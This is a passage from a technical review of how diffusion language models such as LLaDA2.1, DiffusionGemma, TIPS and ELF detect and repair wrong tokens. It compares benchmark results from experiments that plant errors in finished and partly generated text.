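In the first two rows, LLaDA2.1 does the opposite of P2's greedy self-planner, which keeps the 8 when the network is confident of a 6 and remasks it when the network is unsure. The third row shows a weakness of direct replacement. The network gives the 8 only a 10% chance, but two good alternatives split the rest and neither reaches the threshold, so the 8 stays. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) proposes masking suspect tokens instead, so that either alternative could fill the gap later.

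As in PURL, the sampler makes edits and fills in the same pass, but later passes can correct fills that relied on an error. According to *Targeted Remasking*, the sampler works on a block until no blanks remain and no edit passes the threshold, then freezes it. Bie and colleagues also describe an optional mode that reopens earlier blocks for editing in light of later ones.

Editing makes it less risky to fill blanks early. The "Speedy" mode lowers the threshold for filling a blank and relies on edits to correct the resulting errors. In this mode, the 100-billion-parameter version wrote 5.93 tokens per pass and averaged 72.3 across the benchmarks. In Quality mode, it wrote 3.64 tokens per pass and averaged 73.5. The previous model, LLaDA2.0, wrote 3.08 tokens per pass and scored 72.4. These scores reflect changes in training as well as editing, and they don't measure how many errors the edits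 repaired.

LLaDA2.1 learns to edit by training on texts in which random vocabulary tokens replace some of the visible ones, so the uniform-noise formula describes its ideal predictions too. With the example values of a and K, the network would give "Tuesday" a probability of a few in a million, far below the 0.5 threshold. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because "Monday" would still be the top prediction.

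To fix this, Yao takes the training errors from the model itself. The model fills some blanks with its own predictions, then trains to correct the wrong ones and keep the right ones. In the formula, the model's probability of writing v replaces 1/K. Suppose the model writes 8 after "2 × 3 =" 10% of the time, while real text has it 0.2% of the time. With a still at 0.95, the probability that the 8 is genuine falls from 99.95% to 28%. The gain depends on the model writing the token more often than real text does. If "Monday" appears 20% of the time in both, the word is still 95% likely to be genuine, because the context provides no evidence that it is wrong.

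In a short training run on the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1, Yao's method raised accuracy on CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school maths problems, from 82.3% to 87.8%. Edits fell from 4.26 to 1.73 per 100 tokens. Gains on two other benchmarks were below two points, and the score on 30 competition problems didn't change. The CMATH answers also grew from 280 to 435 tokens on average, so better editing may not account for the whole gain. Still, accuracy rose while edits fell, which suggests that many of the original model's edits didn't help.

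All these edits swap one token for another in the same position. If the right answer needs two tokens where the draft has one, every later token has to move. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds deletion and insertion to a model built on the same base as LLaDA2.1. Insertion adds a blank that a later step fills. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) cites a July 2026 report on LLaDA2.2 that adopts "Levenshtein editing", which combines insertion, deletion and replacement.

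### DiffusionGemma: keeping certain predictions and re-randomising the rest

DiffusionGemma's sampler has no rule for editing visible tokens, because it rewrites every position at every step. It decides what to write from the entropy of the network's predictions. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is zero when one token has all of the probability. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives the procedure:

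1. The network produces probabilities for all 256 positions, and the sampler sharpens them somewhat in favour of the likelier tokens.
2. The sampler draws a candidate token at every position from these probabilities.
3. It accepts candidates in order of entropy, lowest first, until the entropies of those already accepted add up to more than 0.1.
4. It fills every other position with a new random token from the vocabulary of 262,000.

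The entropy budget of 0.1 covers the whole canvas. If the network splits its probability 99.9% to 0.1% between two tokens at a position, the entropy there is about 0.008 (using natural logarithms), so the sampler would accept about 13 such positions. A 90% to 10% split has an entropy of 0.33, which is more than the entire budget, so the sampler could accept only one such position in a step, and only as the last position it accepts in that step.

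Engels and colleagues note that the sampler makes this selection from scratch at each step. A planted 8 is therefore not guaranteed to stay. If the network confidently predicts 6, the sampler can write a 6 immediately. If the network gives 6 and 8 similar probabilities, the sampler will probably overwrite the position with a random token. If the network confidently predicts 8, the sampler can write the 8 again.

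The random token in the second case works much like a blank. It removes the 8 from the canvas and is easily recognizable to the network as noise, so the next prediction depends on the context. Google's plain-language guide describes this step as re-noising a token whose probability drops below a threshold. The algorithm in the technical report instead uses the entropy of the whole prediction, so it can skip re-noising a token with a very low probability if the network gives one replacement a high probability.

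A plausible error can avoid both outcomes. Google DeepMind first trained the network to predict the original tokens from the noisy canvas, so its ideal probabilities follow the formula. With a vocabulary of 262,000 and a = 0.95, the break-even point is about one in five million. The network should therefore assign "Monday" a probability close to 1, which would give it very low entropy and make it one of the first tokens that the sampler accepts. The real network may depart from this, partly because later reinforcement learning made its predictions more confident in general. It also doesn't receive a as an input, so it has to infer the noise level from the canvas. If only one token is wrong, the network might infer that there is little noise and be more likely to keep the error.

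The sampler stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the top predictions match those from the previous step. It then returns the top predictions instead of the tokens on the canvas, so an error planted just before the last pass can still disappear, whereas ReMDM would make it permanent.

### The second channel between steps

The sampler re-randomises so many positions that the canvas alone would lose most of what the network computed in the previous pass. The self-conditioning signal preserves this information because its averages of token vectors also cover the positions about to be re-randomised. According to Engels and colleagues, the signal starts at zero, and before each later pass a small network transforms the averages and adds them to the vectors of the tokens on the canvas.

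If an experimenter writes an 8 over a 6 on the canvas alone, the canvas and the signal no longer match. This mismatch is normal for DiffusionGemma, because every re-randomised position combines a meaningless token with a meaningful signal. The network has probably learned to rely on the signal when the two differ, which makes it more likely that a restored 6 is only copied from the signal.

To remove the original token completely, an experimenter has to change more than the canvas:

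- **The signal at the planted position.** Engels and colleagues edit the signal by changing the network's scores before the averaging. The same method could move the probability from 6 to 8.
- **The signal at other positions.** Since the likely tokens at a position include guesses at the final text up to ten positions away, traces of the 6 may remain nearby. The signal further on may also favour a 7 as the answer, which the network worked out from the 6.
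- **The stored encoding of earlier text.** DiffusionGemma reads the prompt and finished canvases through stored internal values. If the error is in a finished canvas, the experimenter has to compute these values again from the altered text.

A simpler option is to set the whole signal to zero for one pass. Half of the examples in Google DeepMind's released training recipe for adapting the model have a zero signal, so the network should handle this reasonably well. But zeroing the signal erases what the previous pass computed about all 256 positions, and it must be done in the clean control too. Both runs should also use the same random draws and the same number of steps. Otherwise the sampler's randomness, or an earlier stop in one run, could be mistaken for an effect of the error.

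The experimenter could also plant the 8 in the canvas alone, in the signal alone, and in both. If the model restores the 6 far more often when only the canvas changes than when both change, most of those repairs depend on the trace of the 6 in the signal. Changing both is a harder test because the 8 then looks like a token the model predicted with confidence. LLaDA2.1 has no such signal, so within an unfinished block, changing the token on the canvas is enough.

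## Experiments that plant errors in finished text

In the simplest repair test, the experimenter replaces some tokens in a complete text, runs one or a few correction passes and counts how many of the original tokens the model restores. Because no blanks remain to be filled, a planted error can do further harm only if it leads the model to change tokens that were already right. Most of these tests use random tokens as the errors, which should be the easiest kind to spot.

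### Random tokens in web text

SCDD, the hybrid-noise model from *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, makes corrections during generation that add up to between 69% and 75% of the length of the text, compared with about 40% for GIDD. This count doesn't distinguish useful repairs from pointless swaps, so SCDD's developers also tested the model on planted errors. They took 128 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, replaced between 5 and 50 tokens in each with random ones, and ran a single denoising step. SCDD handles 512 tokens at a time, so the errors made up roughly 1% to 10% of the text.

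They also measured the text's perplexity under a separate language model, GPT-2 Large. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| Random tokens planted | Touch rate | Restoration rate | Perplexity before the step | Perplexity after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 69.4% | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 65.2% | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64.7% | 44.7 | 24.3 |
| 50 | 100% | 64.4% | 154.8 | 25.5 |

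The touch rate is near-perfect partly because of the step the developers chose. They used the noise level of the last step in a 128-step run, when an exact sampler removes all the noise it can identify.

The step makes text with 50 planted errors far more predictable, but it makes text with 5 slightly less predictable. Extrapolating the "before" column to zero errors gives a perplexity of about 17 for the unaltered texts. Replacing five random words with better ones should therefore have lowered perplexity from 22.0 towards 17, but perplexity rose to 23.8. The most likely reason is that the step also changed some of the roughly 507 correct tokens. The touch and restoration rates miss this damage because they cover only the planted positions.

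### Repairs weighed against damage

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted both in *DSL-LLaDA*. They trained LLaDA for another 1,000 steps on blurred tokens, which they made by adding varying amounts of random noise to the vectors that represent tokens in the network. A heavily blurred token resembles a blank, a lightly blurred one is still clear, and one in between can resemble the wrong token. The network learned to predict the original token at every position.

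For comparison, they gave two other copies of LLaDA the same amount of extra training on the same data. They corrupted the training text only with masks for one copy (MDM-CPT) and with random tokens for the other (XDLM). They then replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens in 100 Wikipedia texts with random ones and recorded each network's predictions after one forward pass. In the table, "fixed" is the share of planted errors where the network predicted the original token, and "kept" is the share of correct tokens that it predicted again.

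| Model | 10% random: fixed / kept | 30% random: fixed / kept | 50% random: fixed / kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 13.1% / 90.9% | 5.9% / 89.3% | 1.1% / 87.4% |
| MDM-CPT (masked noise) | 17.2% / 92.0% | 10.4% / 90.6% | 3.5% / 87.3% |
| XDLM (random tokens) | 70.8% / 82.0% | 55.7% / 71.0% | 33.3% / 45.7% |
| DSL-LLaDA (blurred tokens) | 64.3% / 99.0% | 48.5% / 98.7% | 21.5% / 98.1% |

XDLM has the highest repair rate at every level, but it would be a poor corrector. If a sampler adopted every prediction in a 1,000-token text with 100 errors, XDLM would fix 71 errors and alter 162 correct tokens, leaving 191 wrong tokens. DSL-LLaDA would fix 64 and alter 9, leaving 45. Some of the altered tokens might be acceptable synonyms, but probably not enough to account for the difference. By the same arithmetic, DSL-LLaDA is the only one of the four that reduces the number of errors at any of the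 three levels.

When about a tenth of the text is random, the models trained on some kind of visible noise fix similar shares of the errors: 64.4% for SCDD, 64.3% for DSL-LLaDA and 70.8% for XDLM. SCDD is far smaller than the other two, so size doesn't seem to matter much for this kind of error. The type of training seems to matter more, since more training on filling in blanks raised LLaDA's rate only from 13.1% to 17.2%.

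In a second test, Yu and colleagues blanked 30% of the tokens, replaced some of the visible ones with random tokens, and checked only the predictions at the blanks. This doesn't measure repair, because a network can do well by ignoring the wrong tokens. In the apples sum, it would have to write "6 + 1 = 7" after a planted "2 × 3 = 8". With half of the visible tokens random, LLaDA and MDM-CPT predicted about 12% of the blanks correctly, while XDLM and DSL-LLaDA predicted 23% to 30%. With no random tokens, LLaDA predicted 65% correctly and DSL-LLaDA 67%. So training on visible noise makes a network better at ignoring errors as well as fixing them, but random context still lowers its accuracy a lot.

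DSL-LLaDA corrects random words better than it corrects plausible errors. When Yu and colleagues planted semantic or factual substitutions, such as a wrong but sensible word, the model mostly left them unchanged. They describe it as robust to noisy context, not as a general corrector of facts. This fits the theory for uniform noise, in which a token that suits its context almost always counts as genuine. So the model may well keep 99% of correct tokens for the same reason that it fails to fix false statements.

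### GIDD's correction loop

von Rütte and colleagues didn't plant errors. They let GIDD write a text and then ran a correction loop on the finished result:

1. The network reads the whole text and gives a probability to every token at every position.
2. The loop draws one token per position from these probabilities, after sharpening them towards the likelier tokens.
3. Among the positions where the drawn token differs from the current one, it finds the drawn token with the highest probability and makes that one replacement.
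4. It starts again from the changed text. It stops when nothing changes, or when 32 rounds have gone by without an increase in the share of tokens that are the network's own top choice.

The loop makes one replacement at a time because two replacements chosen in the same pass could clash. The last condition is there because the loop often ends up alternating between versions that the network scores equally.

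The loop replaced up to 10% of the tokens whether or not the model had trained with uniform noise, but the effect on quality was very different. For models trained with some uniform noise, perplexity fell by up to 55%, this time measured by a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the drop, because adding ordinary denoising steps stopped helping at a perplexity of around 200, while the loop brought it below 100.

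GIDD trained without uniform noise changed just as many tokens but hardly improved the text. Even that small gain may come from a rounding error that put about 10 random tokens into each training batch of 262,144. A separate masked model without this error produced worse text after the loop than before.

The likely reason is that the loop relies on predictions at visible positions, which masked training never scores. It also favours the most confident disagreements, which helps only if the model's confidence at visible tokens is informative. In a 1,000-token text with 100 errors, plain LLaDA's top predictions would fix 13 errors and change 82 correct tokens. Each bad replacement then becomes context for the next round.

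Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee that the text is more accurate. In one of GIDD's samples, Alice has 5 apples, gives 2 to Bob and is left with zero. The loop changed "2" to "all", which made the sentence consistent, but a reader would probably have corrected "zero" to "three". In another sample, the loop cleaned up a garbled sentence about manufacturing but also moved a platform from America to Europe. *Denoising is not the End*, which compares correction strategies for models with this kind of hybrid noise, also reports a trade-off between improving a text and preserving its content.

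### Wrong tokens in working programs

Programs offer a better check, because running them shows whether a repair works. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, built a benchmark from correct solutions to short Python problems. They replaced between one and five tokens in each solution with others of the same category:

- **Operators.** In a function that checks whether a number is prime, "==" becomes "!=".
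- **Identifiers.** A variable name becomes another name from the same function, so `range(2, n - 1)` turns into `range(2, k - 1)`.
- **Numbers.** A 2 becomes a 0 that appears elsewhere in the function.

Some substitutions don't break the program, so they ran every altered program and kept only those that failed the tests. A repair counts if the program then passes. This measure is more lenient than a restoration rate because any working token will do, but it is also stricter because a single new mistake elsewhere can make the program fail.

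In each correction round, the network assigns a probability to every token in the function body. The procedure remasks tokens with a probability of 90% or less, and the network fills them in again. The table gives results for programs with one planted error. Open-dCoder is a small diffusion model for code, with 0.5 billion parameters. The "confidence gap" is the average probability of the correct tokens minus that of the planted ones.

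| Model | Confidence gap | Planted token is the least probable | Planted token is among the five least probable | Repaired after one round | Repaired after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.578 | 9.4% | 59.0% | 77.6% | 73.2% |
| LLaDA | 0.235 | 17.8% | 77.0% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| Open-dCoder | 0.106 | 14.7% | 50.9% | 14.3% | 25.1% |

Dream repairs the most programs of the three models, even though it is the worst at ranking the planted token last. The procedure doesn't need a good ranking because the wrong token only has to fall below 90%. Correct tokens that also fall below the threshold do little harm as long as the network fills them in the same way again. Over several rounds it may fill some in differently, which is probably why Dream's score falls. For comparison, GPT-4.1 nano, a small autoregressive model, repaired 80.2% of such programs by rewriting the whole function.

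LLaDA repairs 55.2% in the test on programs, but it fixed at most 13.1% in the test on Wikipedia texts. The tests differ in several ways, including the number of errors and the type of text, but the most important difference is probably that the procedure for programs masks the wrong token before the network predicts a replacement. In the Wikipedia test, the wrong token stayed visible, and the network tended to repeat it. Masked training teaches a network to fill blanks from clean context, so most of the difficulty lies in getting the wrong token masked.

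Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to make wrong tokens easier to detect. They blanked part of each training text, replaced a tenth of the remaining tokens with random ones, and trained the network to predict the original tokens in both the blanked and replaced positions. Correct visible tokens didn't count towards the loss. They gave one copy of LLaDA 2,000 steps of this corrective training and a second copy the same number of steps with blanks only.

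The share of programs in which the planted token was the least probable rose from 17.3% to 69.1% with corrective training and to 39.3% with training on blanks only. The repair rate after one round rose from 55.1% to 72.5% with corrective training and to 60.0% with blanks only. On one dataset, the network with corrective training gave the planted token an average probability of 19%, while its top choice at the same position averaged 87%, so it usually favored a specific alternative rather than just being less confident overall.

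After four rounds, the corrective version's score fell to 62.3%. Most of this drop is an artefact, because the model had learned to put formatting marks around its code and the scoring rule cut off everything after the first mark. With a rule that deletes the marks instead, its score after four rounds is 70.7%.

Zhang and colleagues tried training Open-dCoder on the correct visible tokens as well, which should teach the network to leave them alone. With this extra training, repairs fell from 20.4% after one round to 18.2% after four. Without it, they rose slightly, from 19.7% to 20.5%. The extra training made the network more confident overall, so in 53% of programs no token fell below the threshold in the first round, compared with 44% without it. The effect is modest and comes from one training run of each kind, but it shows that training a network to keep correct tokens can also make it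 keep wrong ones.

### Likelier substitutes and real failures

Corrective training uses random tokens, and even a random substitute of the right category is fairly odd in context. A network might therefore have learned only to detect tokens that look out of place. To test this, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with substitutes to which Open-dCoder assigned high probability. They blanked a position, took the model's five most probable tokens, removed the original, and planted the most probable remaining token of the same category. Typical substitutions changed "<" to ">=" and a starting balance of 0 to 1.

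| Open-dCoder version | Substitute | Planted token is the least probable | Repaired after one round | Repaired after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 14.8% | 14.0% | 25.9% |
| Original | Likely | 9.3% | 9.9% | 21.2% |
| Corrective training | Random | 22.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% |
| Corrective training | Likely | 12.9% | 11.6% | 21.9% |

Likely substitutes are harder for both versions to repair, and they remove most of the advantage that corrective training gives over the original model. For operators the advantage disappears, with the corrective version repairing 8.5% after one round and the original 8.7%. Code with a changed comparison can still look normal, and sometimes only the function's description shows that it is wrong.

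Even so, the drop is smaller than one might expect from the theory for plausible errors. One reason is that the procedure blanks doubtful tokens before predicting them again. Another is that these substitutes weren't very likely in absolute terms. On the set of problems where Zhang and colleagues measured it, a typical substitute had a probability of 0.4% to 1% once the position was blank. That makes it hundreds of times likelier than a random operator or name, but in most cases still far less likely than the original. The model's own mistakes can easily have a probability of 50% or more, and this test provides little evidence about mistakes that likely.

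Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on programs that the small models had written themselves and got wrong, and it repaired almost none of them. No version of the model fixed more than one of the 940 failed programs from the original Open-dCoder, even after 16 rounds, or more than three of the 865 from the corrective version.

Most of the failed programs probably needed more than one token changed. The typical one was 59 token edits away from the reference solution, and only 4 of the 940 were within four edits, though some may have been closer to a different correct solution. The procedure also can't insert or delete tokens. The near-zero result therefore doesn't measure how often single errors are repaired. The same code repaired 17.4% of programs with one planted operator error after one round, so the near-zero result isn't due to a fault in the set-up.

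### Clean surroundings

In all the tests with planted errors, the rest of the text was written with the right token in place, so it usually still contains evidence of what that token was. In "2 × 3 = 8 , 6 + 1 = 7", for example, the 6 in the second equation is evidence that the 8 replaced a 6. Similarly, if a variable in a program has the wrong name on one line, it usually has the right name on the others.

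Planting more errors doesn't solve this. Replacing half of a Wikipedia text with random tokens removes much of the evidence for the original tokens, but the random tokens don't support one another. Using text that the model wrote doesn't solve it either. Zhang and colleagues also planted single errors in programs that each model had generated correctly, but they added each error after the model had finished writing. After one round, LLaDA repaired 55.0% of the errors, Dream 52.8% and Open-dCoder 20.3%.

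An error made during generation can influence the tokens generated after it, and those tokens may then make the error more plausible to the model. Restoration rates measured on finished text therefore probably overstate how often a sampler would undo errors that have had time to spread. GIDD's samples and the failed programs contain text generated around mistakes, but the correct tokens are unknown, so restoration can't be measured. Experimenters have to plant the error while part of the canvas is still blank if they want to observe its influence and also know the correct token.

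## Experiments that plant errors halfway through generation

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment with errors in unfinished text, testing TIPS on LLaDA's drafts. TIPS restored between 42.5% and 76.5% of the random tokens, depending on the setup, and accuracy fell in every setup.

### How TIPS decides what to remask

TIPS adds a planner with about 600,000 parameters to LLaDA and leaves LLaDA's own 8 billion unchanged. Each step works as follows:

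1. LLaDA reads the draft and gives probabilities for every position. At each blank, the most likely token becomes the proposal.
2. The planner receives two numbers per position. One is the log-odds of the proposal (at a blank) or of the current token (at a filled position). The other is the logarithm of that token's probability divided by the probability of its strongest rival.
3. From these numbers, the locations of the blanks and the time elapsed, the planner scores how strongly each position should be visible in the next draft.
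4. The sampler shifts all the scores by the same amount, so that the expected number of visible tokens matches a fixed schedule, and converts them to probabilities.
5. The sampler draws at random for each position. A visible token stays or turns back into a blank, and a blank receives its proposal or stays blank.

The last pass fills every remaining blank and leaves visible tokens alone, so an error that is still visible by then is permanent.

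Suppose the draft has an 8 where LLaDA gives 6 a probability of 90% and 8 a probability of 5%. The planner receives −2.9 for both numbers, which counts heavily against the 8, whereas P2's greedy self-planner would keep it. If the two probabilities are swapped, the planner receives 2.2 and 2.9 and will probably keep the 8. The planner can compare positions, but it doesn't take the tokens themselves as input, so it depends entirely on LLaDA's probabilities.

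Zhang and colleagues trained the planner in two stages. In the first, it learned to keep visible tokens that match a reference solution and remask those that don't. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded runs that ended with the right answer. The drafts in both stages came from LLaDA's own runs, so the planner trained on the model's mistakes rather than on random tokens like those in the test.

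The planner's choice of which tokens to remask seems to affect accuracy, though not by much. In runs with 16 passes, Zhang and colleagues replaced that choice at a single step, remasking the same number of tokens at random positions. Final accuracy, normally 44.4%, fell by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points when they did this at four of the six steps they tried, and hardly changed at the other two. When they also randomized which blanks to fill, accuracy fell for all six steps, by up to 3.9 points.

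### Random tokens three quarters of the way through

For the corruption test, TIPS first answered 1,819 problems in 32 passes each. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a harder set at high-school competition level. Zhang and colleagues kept only the responses with the right answer. For each one, they reconstructed the draft at the three-quarter point, replaced 1, 2, 4 or 8 visible tokens with random ones and let TIPS continue. Each larger set of errors included the smaller ones, and an uncorrupted copy of each draft served as a control.

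They ran the test in three places:

- On the full canvas, TIPS works on all 256 positions together. Its schedule makes about 184 of them visible by this point, and eight passes remain. This test used 1,047 responses.
- In the first of two blocks, about 90 of 128 positions are visible. Four passes remain for this block, followed by 16 for the second. This test used 1,095 responses.
- In the second block, the first is already complete and four passes remain. This test used 948 responses. The other 147 had fewer than eight ordinary tokens visible in the second block, probably because most of the answer fitted in the first.

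The table gives the restoration rate, followed by the change in answer accuracy from the clean control, in percentage points.

| Errors planted | Full canvas | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% / −0.8 | 76.5% / −3.2 | 66.4% / −1.4 |
| 2 | 42.5% / −1.5 | 75.4% / −2.8 | 65.1% / −2.4 |
| 4 | 43.8% / −3.0 | 71.8% / −5.6 | 63.8% / −5.2 |
| 8 | 46.4% / −5.6 | 66.6% / −6.8 | 57.2% / −11.6 |

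In the first block, planting one error lowered accuracy slightly more than planting two, even though the two included that same error. TIPS draws its decisions at random, and the results come from one trained planner and one run per condition, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little.

Within a block, the restoration rate falls with more errors. This makes sense because eight errors are nearly 9% of the block's visible positions, so the context is noticeably worse. On the full canvas, the rate rises slightly with more errors, for no obvious reason.

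The full canvas also has the lowest restoration rates, although TIPS still has seven chances to remask a token there and only three in a block. Zhang and colleagues trained the two planners separately, and in ordinary runs the block version remasks visible tokens about twice as often per step. Some of its extra restorations may therefore have happened by chance rather than through detection. Zhang and colleagues don't report a touch rate, so some of the unrestored tokens may be acceptable replacements.

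Even the full-canvas rates are well above LLaDA's best rate of 13.1% on Wikipedia texts, where the random tokens stayed visible. However, the texts and the number of errors differ.

Once TIPS restores a token, the token almost always stays. Across all twelve conditions, 27,143 planted errors ended as the original token, and only 17 others returned to the original at some point and then changed again. Most restorations happen before the final pass. With eight errors in the first block, TIPS restored 5,011 tokens during its ordinary steps and 819 in the final pass. Blanks filled after a restoration can use the corrected token, but any that TIPS filled while the error was still there may already reflect it.

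### Most unrestored errors leave the answer intact

With eight errors on the full canvas, TIPS restores an average of 3.7 tokens and leaves 4.3 that differ from the original. Some of those left are probably nonsense, but 93.5% of the answers are still right, compared with 99.1% in the clean control.

One likely reason is that the answer was often already in the draft. LLaDA can fill positions near the end early, and Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that ended correctly, so an answer already filled in at the three-quarter point was probably right. A random word in the middle of the explanation can't change that answer unless TIPS remasks the answer. The test doesn't separate these cases from ones where the model still had to write the answer and worked around the error.

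The first-block results support this explanation. Suppose that all the harm came from errors that TIPS didn't restore. With one planted error, dividing the accuracy loss by the unrestored share gives the following rough costs:

| Where the error was | Unrestored | Accuracy loss | Answers lost per unrestored error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full canvas | 57.5% | 0.8 points | 1 in 75 |
| Second block | 33.6% | 1.4 points | 1 in 25 |
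| First block | 23.5% | 3.2 points | 1 in 7 |

An error left in the first block becomes fixed context for the whole second block, where the model often still has to write the answer. So the setup with the highest restoration rate is also where an unrestored error does the most harm. The estimates of this harm are approximate, because an error that TIPS restores too late can also lead to a wrong answer.

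The errors probably look less harmful here than they would in general, because the test includes only the 58% to 60% of problems that TIPS answered correctly. On problems the model can barely solve, the draft would contain mistakes of its own and probably less evidence for the right token.

Planting the same token a quarter of the way through, instead of halfway, would give TIPS more passes to remove it, but more of the text would also be written while the token was there. The test doesn't show which effect would be larger.

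### Changes at other positions

In all twelve conditions, visible tokens without planted errors were more likely to differ from the original response than they were in the clean control. The excess ranges from 0.08 to 1.05 percentage points and generally grows with the number of errors. With eight errors in the first block, 1.20% of these tokens ended up different, against 0.15% in the control. The planted errors therefore do little damage to text that is already there.

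But this count leaves out the positions that were blank when the error went in, where an error would probably have the most influence. On the full canvas, about 72 positions were blank. In the first-block test, about 38 were blank in that block and all 128 in the next, which together make up most of the canvas. Low drift in this test is therefore weak evidence that errors don't spread.

Random substitution also keeps every other token in its place, which makes repair easier than after an error that changes the length of the text. *Beyond Replacement* includes a small case study of a model that can insert and delete tokens. Tokens were corrupted while the model decoded six versions of the same word problem, and the same corruption was applied to a model trained without these edits. The editing model recovered the exact target in three cases where the other model failed, but not in the other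 three. The cases were chosen to illustrate both successes and failures, so they show that exact recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

### Deleting tokens instead of replacing them

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) tested the effect of replacing tokens with blanks, which withhold information from the network but, unlike random tokens, don't give it false information. Lu took Wikipedia passages of 10 to 25 tokens, blanked 40% of each and had LLaDA fill in the blanks over 32 steps. At a chosen step, Lu turned 20% of the tokens the model had filled in so far back into blanks and let the run continue. Accuracy is the share of blanks that end with the original token.

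| When the tokens were remasked | Total accuracy loss | Loss at remasked positions | Loss at other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 3.13 points | 0.16 points | 2.96 points |
| Peak, between steps 15 and 18 | 10.96 points | 10.92 points | 0.03 points |

Deleting tokens early mostly harms other positions, which suggests that they lose context they needed. Deleting them later harms almost only the deleted tokens, partly because most other positions may already be filled and can't change unless the sampler reopens them.

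The size of the peak is harder to explain. Losing 11 points by remasking 20% of the tokens means that, on balance, about 55% of the remasked tokens went from right to wrong. The network should probably refill most of them correctly, since it has at least as much context as it had the first time. In TIPS, more than 90% of remasked tokens come back unchanged.

A possible explanation is that the sampler didn't refill the remasked positions. Each passage has only about nine blanks for 32 steps. If the number of blanks to fill at each step is fixed in advance, the sampler may have used up its quota before step 15, leaving the remasked positions blank and therefore wrong. The quota could also explain the early losses elsewhere, because refilling a token remasked at step 2 would leave one fewer fill for the other blanks.

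The location of the peak also fits this explanation. When Lu used a 16-step schedule or blanked half of each passage, the largest loss came at the last step. These results cast doubt on Lu's conclusion that there is a sensitive period in the middle of generation.

The sizes of the losses in this test and the TIPS test aren't comparable, because Lu counts missing words in short passages and Zhang and colleagues count wrong answers to maths problems. Neither study compared deletion and corruption directly by taking the same draft at the same step, blanking a token in one run, and replacing the same token with a random one in another.

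### Changing one step of a failing run

The reverse experiment takes a run that goes wrong and replaces one of its early choices with a better one. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026) did this in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, using samplers that never revise a committed token. At each step, these samplers fill every blank in the current window where the network's top prediction has a probability of at least 90%. If no blank meets that threshold, a fallback rule fills only the blank with the most confident prediction, even if it is far from the text written so far.

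Makarov and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved when it wrote strictly from left to right but failed with this sampler. In each failed run, they found the first step where the two versions differed. They then replayed the run but changed that step so that the sampler committed only the token at the leftmost blank and any confident tokens directly after it. Later steps ran as usual. As a control, they changed up to four earlier steps of the same run in the same way.

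The experiment covered two models, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion and Fast-dLLM v2, in five combinations of model, test set and window size. Changing the step where the runs first differed repaired more answers than changing a control step, by 7 to 39 percentage points. In these runs, a single early choice often decided the outcome. By contrast, one random token in a full-canvas TIPS draft spoiled less than 1% of answers.

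Several differences could account for this. The choices came earlier, the samplers couldn't undo them, and Makarov and colleagues selected runs that had already failed, so they knew a correct answer was possible. The windows were also wider than those used in training, which makes such failures more common.

The choices were also more damaging than a random word. The worst was an early end-of-text token, which forces the model to fit the whole answer into the space before it. With a window of 256 positions, the smaller Nemotron model got only 26% of answers right when the fallback rule had placed such a token early. It solved 85% to 89% of the same problems when the sampler could place the token only at the leftmost blank. Nothing about the token itself shows that the space before it is too short.

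### Small edits fade in continuous models

In a continuous diffusion model, each position on the canvas holds a vector, a list of numbers that starts as noise. The network moves all the vectors towards ones that represent words, and they are converted to tokens only at the end. Reading off the words at intermediate steps shows the text forming gradually. In an example from *ELF* (2026), which introduces a model of this type, the text begins as repeated tokens, then forms meaningful phrases, and finally improves in grammar and word choice.

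An experimenter can push a vector slightly towards another word, which isn't possible with a token. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, tried this because ELF uses too few rare words. For part of the run, they repeatedly moved the vectors at chosen positions towards rare words, or towards random real words as a control. Later steps undid the small moves, and rare words made up 4.5% to 5.0% of the text, compared with 4.7% without intervention.

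Stronger edits lasted but damaged the text. In the middle of the run, Yang and Pan replaced the vectors at 3% to 15% of positions with those of definite words and held them there. The share of strings that aren't words rose from 2.28% to two to five times that. Holding the same positions without changing their words raised it only to 2.48%, so most of the damage came from the new vectors. In their experiments, a word reliably survived only if they supplied it before the first step and held it in place throughout. Even then, 13% of the words came out as a different string until they added rules to stop word fragments from merging. Their final method therefore restarts the whole run whenever it adds words.

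The rare words were meant to improve the text, but they faded just as the random words did. The fading of small edits therefore doesn't show that the model can distinguish errors from improvements, even though it looks like a high repair rate. A simpler explanation is that each word corresponds to a region of possible vectors, so a small push usually leaves a vector in the same region and later steps move it back towards the middle.

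Yang and Pan found evidence for this in another test, where they added noise to human-written text and had ELF reconstruct it. When they replaced the errors in ELF's predicted vectors with random errors of the same size, at least 99.9% of the words stayed the same. At one noise level, ELF's own errors changed 90% of the rarest words, nearly always to more common ones. Like models that work with tokens, ELF absorbs random errors much more easily than the errors it tends to make.

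Errors can also spread between positions in a continuous model, even in the last pass. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) took finished ELF vectors, kept eight in each text unchanged and disturbed the ones around them. When ELF converted the vectors into words in its last pass, 1.1% to 2.4% of the words at the protected positions changed, depending on the version of the model.

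In *Don't Let It Fade*, Kim and Do (2025) describe the same fading as a practical problem and call it "update-forgetting". They worked with TESS, a model in which each position holds a score for every word in the vocabulary. Between denoising steps, a separate classifier adjusts the scores to give the text a chosen property, such as a positive tone. The next denoising step can reverse the adjustment, as in one example where "clean" turned back into "dirty". On average, the classifier's confidence that the text had the right tone fell by 3% to 4% between one adjustment and the next. It often fell by more than 10% when the denoising step changed the words that most influenced the classifier.

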